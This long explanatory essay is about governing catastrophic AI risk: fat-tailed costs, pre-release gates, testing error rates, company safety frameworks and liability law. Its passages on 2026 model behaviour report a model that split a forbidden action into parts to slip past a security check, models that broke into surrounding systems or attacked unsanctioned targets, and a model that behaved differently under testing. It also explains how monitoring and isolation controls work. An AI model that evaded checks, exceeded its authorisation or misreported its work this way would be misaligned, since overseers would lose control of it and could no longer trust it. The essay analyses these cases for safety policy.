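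The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion about climate change in 2009. He studied fat-tailed risks, in which very large losses are rare but much less rare than one might expect. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than x is 1/x². Losses between 1 and 10 then add 1.8 to the average loss, those between 10 and 100 add 0.18, and those between 100 and 1,000 add 0.018. The average is 2, and one can safely ignore the most extreme cases. If the chance is 1/x instead, each of these ranges adds 2.3, and so does every tenfold range after them, so the average has no limit.

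Weitzman argued that our ignorance about the climate produces tails of this kind. Each further loss also hurts more as people become poorer, so the most extreme cases matter more than their size suggests. Under his assumptions, society should give up any share of its income, however large, to reduce the risk. He did not recommend this, but concluded that a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about the worst cases, even if the analysis hardly mentions them.

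In the worked example, suppose that D is probably 1,000 but has a 1 in 100 chance of being 1,000,000. Its average is then about 11,000, of which 10,000 comes from the unlikely case. An analyst who used the most likely figure would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about 11.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only in the special case where the harm of losing a little more grows without limit as people approach having nothing, and the worst outcomes are not too rare. Robert Pindyck added that if there is a limit to how bad a loss can be, a fat tail does not always justify spending more than a thin one. In 2015, Ian Martin and Pindyck argued that when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, it may be worth paying to prevent any one of them but not all of them, because each payment leaves it poorer and makes the next one harder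 to afford. Money spent on preventing engineered pandemics, for instance, is not available for preventing cyber attacks or climate change.

These replies remove the infinite answer, but Weitzman's practical warning still applies. When nobody can put an upper limit on the harm a technology could do, the result of the calculation depends mostly on how large a loss the analyst decides to include.

### What delay costs

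Waiting looked cheap in the worked example because the technology lasted for only two periods and study took only one. Suppose instead that it would be useful for many periods and that a reliable study takes n of them. Waiting is better than immediate release if

n < 1 + (pD − b) / [(1 − p)b]

When the expected harm, pD, is much larger than one period's benefit, b, the longest worthwhile wait is roughly pD/b periods. With p at 1 percent, the government should be willing to wait about ten periods for a reliable answer. The technology's useful life does not affect this limit, as long as it exceeds the length of the study.

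How long the technology would be useful does affect the choice between releasing it and banning it permanently. If it would be useful for twenty periods, releasing it at once is worth 9.81, compared with 0 for never releasing it. A government that cannot learn anything by waiting may therefore do better to accept a 1 percent chance of the disaster than to ban the technology. This conclusion does not hold if the disaster would also destroy the society that would have enjoyed the benefits.

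The ratio pD/b explains why waiting is easy to defend in some cases and hard in others. Mirror bacteria offer almost no benefit that chemists cannot get in other ways, so b is close to zero and the acceptable wait is very long. Waiting is harder to defend for gene drives because malaria kills so many people. If a gene drive would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. Those who want to wait need to show that the expected harm avoided by waiting is larger.

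People easily overlook the harm caused by waiting. A regulator who approves a dangerous product will have to face its victims, but nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed product would have saved. A 1980 magazine essay on the Cato Institute's website argues that people live longer largely because they have become richer, so precautionary rules that substantially lower living standards will indirectly shorten lives. That is a fair point about expensive rules that affect the whole economy, but it gives little reason to oppose a cheap restriction on a few dangerous experiments.

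Delay can also mean missing a chance to act that never returns, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. The post adds that waiting is better only if people expect to know more later or expect the action itself to improve. A developer who stops work for six months without planning any study gains no option value from the delay.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that regulation is also hard to reverse, because governments seldom repeal rules, and so regulators should be slow to adopt them before they know more. This objection is weaker when a rule specifies what evidence would justify lifting it, or expires unless renewed.

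Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that even a long delay in technology is worth accepting if it makes extinction less likely, because an enormous number of people could live in the future if humanity survives. He calculated that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist as fully as those alive today, and patients who would die during the delay could reasonably object. The argument also covers only extinction, and many of the catastrophes that worry governments would leave most people alive.

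For AI, all three numbers in pD/b are disputed. The range for p at the start, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, alone changes the acceptable wait in the worked example from one period to about 111 periods.

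## How does a pre-release gate work, and what can it detect?

A pre-release gate delays the release of a technology until it meets safety conditions set in advance. For AI models, developers have so far written most of these conditions themselves.

### From a named harm to a decision

A gate against a very large harm usually has six steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, includes all of them.

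1. Name the harm. OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", by which it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks three areas in which AI could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and the use of AI to improve AI.
2. Set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a danger without precedent. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.
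3. Test the model. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers. If it needs more evidence, it adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker might get round the refusals.
4. Judge the safeguards. Staff list the ways the harm could come about, choose safeguards against each, and measure how well those safeguards work.
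5. Decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders take the decision. They can release the model, hold it back, or choose staged access, which means starting with a few vetted users and widening access step by step.
6. Keep watching. People go on finding ways to get more out of a model, so OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

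The first step limits all the others because OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition means that people would feel the harm at once or have no practical way to repair it, which comes close to describing a harm whose first occurrence would be catastrophic. OpenAI also accepts that new dangers may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, so it agrees with much of the objection to trial and error.

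The requirement that a danger be measurable is harder to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the policy applies only to specific, named dangers. The harms people can learn least about beforehand are often the hardest to measure, so a developer is more likely to leave them out. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers it doesn't yet understand well enough, including models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and may later move them to the list of dangers it tracks. This is reasonable, since nobody can write a test without knowing what to look for. But a model could pass every test for the tracked dangers and still have an ability that is only on the second list, or on neither.

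Testers also can't directly check whether a model crosses a threshold such as helping a novice make a weapon, so they use substitutes that range from exam questions to supervised laboratory work with harmless materials. An easy test is informative mainly when the model fails it. A model that can't answer textbook questions probably can't guide a novice through an experiment, but one that answers them all may still be little use in a laboratory. The developer then needs a harder test, and if the model passes that too, sceptics can point to a step the test left out. Developers and their critics could avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand which result would justify holding a model back.

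### Why drug trials can start small

People who want a legal gate for AI often use drug approval as their model. In *An FDA for AI?*, named after the US agency that approves medicines, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask how well the comparison works. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator needs both powers because a firm could ignore the test results if nobody could veto its product, and a regulator without test results would have little basis for a veto.

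A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on a few dozen people, usually healthy, to see whether it is toxic. Later trials involve patients and grow to hundreds or thousands of people. Regulators can allow this because a small trial can harm only a small number of people. If a drug damages livers, the damage will appear in one volunteer before it affects a million people, and doctors, who have known for decades what to look for, can stop the trial. This is the case in the worked example about waiting where harm shrinks with the scale of the trial.

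Drug trials still leave some risk. By the 3/n rule, if none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, regulators can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, so a million later patients could still include about a thousand cases. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval and can withdraw them. This monitoring is weaker than the trials. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

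A gate against a first-occurrence catastrophe cannot build up evidence in this way. A developer could not test whether a model helps people start epidemics by giving it to fifty people, then to five hundred, and counting the epidemics that followed. Even one would be the catastrophe the gate is meant to prevent, and finding none would prove little, because so few of the users would have tried to start one. The developer has to rely on proxy tests and an argument that connects them to the real danger. Ord and colleagues showed, using the risks of physics experiments as an example, that the chance that such an argument is flawed can easily matter more than the calculated risk.

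Carpenter and Ezell describe several other ways in which AI fits drug regulation poorly:

- A molecule stays the same after approval, but people can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it may then be able to do things that nobody tested.
- Regulators know most of the ways a drug can injure someone and can put probabilities on them. With AI, they may have to consider harms that nobody has yet imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but those tests did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.
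- A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without much danger, whereas someone might steal a model that has failed its tests.

They don't rule out approval for AI. Better tests might make it more suitable, and the high cost of training the most capable models may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. They also warn regulators not to impose the strictest possible rule just because an exercise produced a horrific hypothetical outcome.

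Part of the approach used for drugs carries over to AI. Staged access can reveal that a model ignores instructions or deletes files, because these failures are common enough to appear among a few hundred early users and do limited damage. It is much worse at detecting whether one user in ten million could use the model to do something terrible.

### How often would a gate be wrong?

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models to a gate and 20 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 16 dangerous models and lets 4 through, but it also holds back 98 of the 980 harmless models. As a result, 86 percent of the 114 holds are false alarms.

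That figure mostly reflects how rare the dangerous models are, and it doesn't show that the test is useless. If 200 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would stop 160 of them and hold back 80 harmless models, so only a third of the holds would be false alarms. In the original example, a model that passes has about a 1 in 220 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 50 before the test. The test removes most of the danger, but 1 in 220 is still a high risk if the harm would be a catastrophe.

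The developer can catch more dangerous models by lowering the score that triggers a hold, but this also holds back more harmless ones. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the scores of dangerous and harmless models follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Score that triggers a hold | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back | Share of holds that are false alarms |
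|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 12 | 10 | 54% |
| Medium (the example above) | 16 | 4 | 98 | 86% |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 294 | 94% |
| Very low | nearly 20 | 0.3 on average | 490 | 96% |

Moving from the medium score to the low one stops about three more dangerous models and holds back 196 more harmless ones, or about 68 harmless models for each dangerous one. Moving from the low score to the very low one holds back about 258 for each. Which score to use therefore depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one. If every dangerous release caused the harm in the earlier worked example, which was 1,000 times as large as one period's benefit, and every false alarm lost one period's benefit, even the very low score would be worth using. If only one dangerous release in ten led to the disaster, the expected harm would fall to 100 times that benefit, and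 the low score would be the best of the four.

A false alarm need not do much harm if the developer can check it quickly. OpenAI's deep dives serve partly as a check on the results of its automated tests. Suppose a deep dive catches 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Applied to the 114 models on hold, it would keep about 15 of the 16 dangerous models and release all but about 5 of the 98 harmless ones. It would not catch the 4 dangerous models that passed the first test, so the developer should also carefully check some of the models that passed.

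These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Developers have released too few frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to measure how often a test fails, and for the worst harms they have no real cases to check the results against. The errors may also cluster, because a test that misses a danger in one model will probably miss it in the next. The four misses might therefore be four successive models from the same company.

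Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, explains how such misses could arise. A developer with a narrow list of threats will put a model in too low a class if the model's real danger is not on the list. A developer that tests each model separately may miss dangers that appear only in combination, as when an attacker uses two models that each fall below the threshold. Both misses can happen even when the test works as its designers intended. Kasirzadeh recommends setting the thresholds for the higher levels much more conservatively until better methods exist, which would mean moving down the table.

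### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy graded models by safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to retesting a model each time the computing power used to train it grew fourfold. Kasirzadeh, who examined the policy, objected that Anthropic had not yet defined the highest levels and had not properly justified setting the threshold for a catastrophe at thousands of deaths. A developer could avoid stricter rules by arguing for a higher threshold.

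Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company tries to test often enough to get a warning before a model reaches one.

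OpenAI's policy also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

The argument for such exceptions is sound, because holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the exceptions weaken the gate when it matters most. If every developer promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful developer largely determines how safe all of them will be.

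### What they decided in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar tool. In September it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. It released that model to the public. Reaching a threshold under these policies usually triggers stronger safeguards, not necessarily a ban.

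OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra followed the steps of a gate more visibly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, warned about Critical cyber capability and reported that OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, from test results of the previous few days. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that by 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra had reached the Critical level.

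OpenAI based this finding on several kinds of test. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a well-protected web browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and worked out how to exploit them. Irregular found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because a model can reach the Critical level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or by carrying out complete attacks of a new kind.

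The safeguards were harder to judge. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. A good refusal rate therefore isn't enough by itself, although the actual danger is lower than this calculation suggests because OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and can act against suspicious accounts. OpenAI decided that all the layers together reduced the risk enough to release Astra. It gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

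The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company's pauses in August covered only part of Astra's development, and smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It is debatable whether these pauses met that requirement. OpenAI also wrote that month that it needed an approach beyond the current framework, and it was still writing some of the conditions for a model it had already built.

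OpenAI next held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The company never released it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after OpenAI announced the delay (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). By then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

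In the same month OpenAI staged access to a more specialised product, GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work. OpenAI had already used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's developer had begun to release fixes.

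Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so the pledge was evidently not necessary for a pause, but without it outsiders have less reason to count on another.

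These decisions are evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay, but weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold back GPT-6.1. Its complaint, as Bloomberg quotes it, included how the model reported its work to users, and customers also dislike an assistant that exceeds its instructions. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only in the hands of a very few people. Outsiders also hear mostly about the models a company held back, and seldom about those it nearly held back but then released.

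### What long use reveals

OpenAI's tests missed some of the behavior of the model that posted its results on GitHub, partly because the model was so persistent. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying, and a test that ends early gives a model little time to find a way around the barrier.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour of work. A one-hour test will miss the problem 99 times out of 100, but in a week of continuous work the model has about an 82 percent chance (1 − 0.99^168) of going wrong at least once. Even 300 clean one-hour tests would only just rule out an hourly rate above 1 percent, and they could not detect a fault that appears only on the third day of continuous work.

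Long tasks also make it harder to recognise a violation. In one case OpenAI describes, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model split the forbidden action into parts that the check did not recognise, and said openly that it did this to get past the check. A monitor that looked at each part separately could have approved them all. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it trained this model to remember them better.

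Before restoring limited use of the model, OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious evasion in the several weeks after use resumed. The replays are good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the failures it knew about, but they don't measure how many others remain.

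Limited, monitored use before wider access is a good way to handle failures that a few employees can survive. It doesn't help if the first serious failure would be a disaster. In that case, even limited use must wait for strong evidence that the model cannot cause one.

### Different tests, different answers

A model's results can also depend heavily on the situation testers choose. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faced very hard tasks and could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But in AISI's tests with simulated software projects, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

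The two tests set different tasks, so neither result refutes the other. OpenAI had based its test on a known incident and had trained Astra with special attention to staying within its authorised limits. Such a test is good at showing whether the same failure would happen again. AISI tested a different temptation and found that Astra's good behaviour did not extend to it. A gate that relied on either test alone would have given a misleading picture of the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, which makes a good result less reassuring.

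### The developer as its own judge

At OpenAI, the people who recommend a release decision and those who make it all work for the company that will earn money from the release. A board committee oversees them. Under OpenAI's framework, outside experts test a model or its safeguards if the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Even an honest developer could set the threshold too high, or stop looking for faults too soon, because it expects its product to be safe.

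The developer has some advantages as a tester because it knows the model best, can start testing long before anybody else has access, and can change the training when it finds a fault. Someone else could review its evidence without repeating all the tests. Kasirzadeh suggests having panels of outside experts help refine the classification, and making developers bear financial consequences if they misclassify a model's risk. Those consequences would give a company a reason to look for dangers it would rather not find, as long as a wrong classification came to light before the catastrophe.

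Being strict also puts any single developer at a serious disadvantage, since a rival can release a similar model within months. WPXI quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart. This helps explain why both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions for competition into their policies, and why Amodei now wants the government to require testing.

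### Where the gate should stand

A check at release comes too late for some of the harms it is meant to prevent. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during testing by developers and their partners. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that once a dangerous model exists, somebody may steal it or release it by accident, even if its developer decides never to sell it. The essay proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build, and require evidence of safety before developers start building.

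Before training, a developer has no model to test and can only forecast what it will be able to do, based on its planned size and the abilities of earlier models. Suppose such a forecast caught 60 percent of the dangerous models in the earlier example and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest. A gate based on it would stop 12 of the 20 dangerous models and hold back 294 harmless ones, which is much worse than the result from testing finished models.

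Using both checks would let fewer dangerous models through. If their errors were independent, only about 1.6 of the 20 would pass both, but the two checks together would hold back about 363 harmless models. Each place for the gate has a similar trade between the quality of the evidence and how much could already have gone wrong:

| Place for the gate | Evidence available | What could already have gone wrong |
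|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from earlier models | Nothing involving this model |
| Before use inside the company | Tests of the model in isolation | Escape or theft during training and testing |
| Before access for vetted users | Monitored use by staff | Harmful actions by the model during that use |
| Before wide release | Experience with vetted users | Misuse or leaks by those users |

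A gate before outside access covers most of the risk when the danger comes mainly from the public, such as novices who want help with a weapon, provided the developer keeps the model secure. A model that might attack other systems by itself needs an earlier gate. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for Critical models, and the company has since added more checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and outside release, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During training, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses in the barriers.

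OpenAI estimated in August that such monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. If a possible breach of an important security boundary sets off an alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. This rule requires staff to justify continuing, as the objection to trial and error would recommend, but a false alarm only interrupts an experiment.

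Anthropic has also begun to treat internal use as a separate decision. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on future ones, according to Scripps News. The wait is a precaution, because a model could influence its successors without reaching a customer. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who think that some of the newest models may never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories. Anthropic told Axios that doing so does not remove the risk.

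Somebody has to run the model for the first time to test it, however early the gate is. The developer must choose the barriers for that test before knowing how capable the model is, so it has to build them for a more dangerous model than it expects.

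## Why require safety before release instead of payment after harm?

Requiring safety before release can hold back many harmless products for each dangerous one it stops. The usual alternative is liability, under which people may act without permission but must pay for the damage they cause. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains that drivers who have to pay for injuries have a reason to slow down and skip unnecessary trips.

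Suppose a delivery company has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1 million. On average, it would pay $10,000 a year. Brakes that halve the risk would save it $5,000 a year, so it will buy them if they cost less than that. The company makes the right choice even if no official knows about brakes.

### When the firm cannot pay

This reasoning fails if the company could not pay for the accident. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four things that determine whether society should rely on liability or on safety rules set in advance:

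1. whether officials or the people who create the risk know more about it
2. whether those people could pay in full for the harm
3. whether anybody would sue them
4. what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when firms know more about their own risks than officials do. It also often costs less, because courts get involved only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for the harm it caused or would probably escape a lawsuit.

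Suppose a firm worth $100 billion releases an AI model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Filan says American regulators value a life at $10 million, so this is roughly the harm of killing a million people. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm cannot pay more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected payment is at most $10 million. Liability alone therefore gives the firm reason to spend only a hundredth of what preventing the harm would be worth.

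Spending $50 million on extra tests that would halve the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $5 million in expected damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to run them. Liability also gives the firm no reason to add a safeguard that would turn a $10 trillion disaster into a $200 billion one, because the firm loses the same amount in any disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

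Managers have other reasons to be careful, since they care about their reputations and might die in the disaster. But victims might never find out who was responsible. Investigators blamed restaurant workers in Oregon and tainted meat in Sverdlovsk, and an epidemic that began with help from an AI model could be just as hard to trace. If victims had only an even chance of proving their case, the firm would expect to pay at most $5 million.

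A regulator can avoid both problems by penalising the firm for skipping the tests, whether or not any harm follows. Suppose the fine is $1 billion and a firm that skips the tests has a one in ten chance of being caught. The expected fine is then $100 million, twice the cost of the tests, and the firm can afford the full fine if it is caught.

But the regulator first has to know which tests to require. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because firms may escape paying for harm and regulators lack information. It concludes that society generally does best to use both.

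### Courts and insurers without past cases

In 1932 an American court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though many tugs did not have one. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the case to show that a company can be negligent even if it follows its industry's usual practice. They infer that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry legal weight, because a court can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

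But the judges knew what a radio cost, what the lost cargo was worth, and how a weather report would have helped. Weil points out that someone suing an AI developer for negligence would usually have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. This is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe. Courts also seldom ask whether a company should have built the product at all, just as they seldom ask whether a driver's trip was necessary.

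In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says he would prefer strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities, and he gives the examples of a neighbour who uses dynamite or keeps a tiger. He thinks courts could treat the training and release of some AI systems the same way, but probably won't without a better understanding of the risks.

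Europe has moved partly in this direction. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but a revised directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless, though the maker still cannot pay more than it owns.

Insurers depend on past cases even more than courts do. A car insurer can set prices from millions of earlier accidents and charge careful drivers less. An insurer asked to cover the first AI catastrophe has no past claims to work from, and by the 3/n rule it could learn very little from a few dozen releases without a disaster. Insurers narrowed their cover for cyber attacks by states only after NotPetya.

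### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A government could require developers to buy insurance, which would make more money available for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers' work. Weil told Filan that the largest policies currently tend to cover around $10 billion. With that much cover, the firm in the example and its insurer could together pay $110 billion. Their combined expected payment would be $11 million, only about 1 percent of the expected harm. If the government required cover for the full $10 trillion, nobody would sell it, and the requirement would amount to a ban.

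Nuclear power raised this problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what they might owe, so Congress limited their liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now requires the operator of a large American reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that amount.

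As Kierans and colleagues explain, the limit helps victims get paid quickly but does not reduce the damage. Sharing the payments also gives every reactor owner a reason to care how the others run their plants, because each may have to pay for another's accident. AI developers could form a similar pool. If ten firms worth $100 billion each pledged everything they owned to cover one another's liabilities, their combined expected payment would be $100 million, or a tenth of the expected harm in the example.

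Japan did not limit its reactor operators' liability, but required them to hold only ¥120 billion of cover per site. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion. Tepco, the operator, could not have paid this alone, so the government had to lend it money and take control of it. Unlimited liability was therefore only partly useful as a deterrent. Both countries also required reactors to be licensed before they could run, so neither relied on liability alone.

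### Can smaller cases pay for the largest ones?

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of such disasters before one happens. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

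In his main example, somebody tells an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and a few hundred become ill and sue. In addition to their injuries, the jury considers what the developer should have known about the chance that such a system would do something far worse.

Suppose the jury accepts Weil's illustrative odds of 1 in 10,000 that the system would kill a million people and 1 in a million that it would wipe out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk adds $1 billion to the punitive damages. The second adds $80 billion, because eight billion lives would be valued at $80 quadrillion. The total would be at least $81 billion, and more if a smaller case was unlikely to occur before the disaster.

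The proposal works only if smaller cases are likely enough. Setting extinction aside, if the chance of a smaller case is q, the punitive damages in that case must be $1 billion divided by q for the firm in the earlier example to expect to pay $1 billion. Because the firm can pay no more than $100 billion, q must be at least 1%.

| Chance of a smaller case | Damages needed | What the firm can pay | Expected payment | Share of the expected harm |
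|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| None | No award is possible | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |

In this example, punitive damages can fully correct the firm's incentives if the chance of a smaller case is at least 1 percent, or at least 81 percent if the risk of extinction is included. The proposal adds almost nothing when smaller cases are no more likely than the catastrophe.

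Weil argues that the cases need not actually happen, because developers will be careful if they expect to be sued. But he told Filan that other policies would be needed for any kinds of harm that were unlikely to produce near misses. This is a large concession, because it applies to any harm whose first occurrence is a catastrophe without precursors.

The AI agents that attacked strangers in the summer of 2026 are close to the cases he has in mind, so his proposal might help considerably with agents that ignore their limits. It seems less suited to biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks went unnoticed at the time, and victims cannot sue over an undiscovered attempt. They would also have to persuade a court that a developer should pay for a crime committed by one of its users. There is some precedent for this. According to Kierans and colleagues, a nuclear operator with inadequate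 security can remain liable for harm caused by an intruder.

Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller harms without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, one reply acknowledges this danger and recommends higher damages where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. A developer that only taught its model not to deceive drug-trial volunteers would then gain less than one that made the model more honest in general.

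A jury would have to quantify how close an incident came to disaster, and nobody can yet calculate this for the attack on Hugging Face. Weil answers that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently award too much or too little, which would be a good answer if the firm could pay any award. Suppose the right award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to give $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is correct, but our firm can pay at most $100 billion, so it pays $60 billion on average and would be less careful than it should be.

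The law would have to change as well. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far such damages can exceed compensation for the injury. Weil doubts courts will remove these obstacles on their own, though he thinks state legislatures could remove the first. By February 2026 he had combined the idea with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

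In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should merely fill gaps until regulation is in place. His best argument against relying on regulation is that officials don't know what makes an AI system safe. He wants developers to look for the right precautions themselves, and to delay a release by six months if better tools would then be available. His argument is a good reason to keep liability, but a developer that expects to pay for only a hundredth of the harm has little reason to wait.

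### What present law requires before release

The European Union has the strongest current rules. Its AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval to release them.

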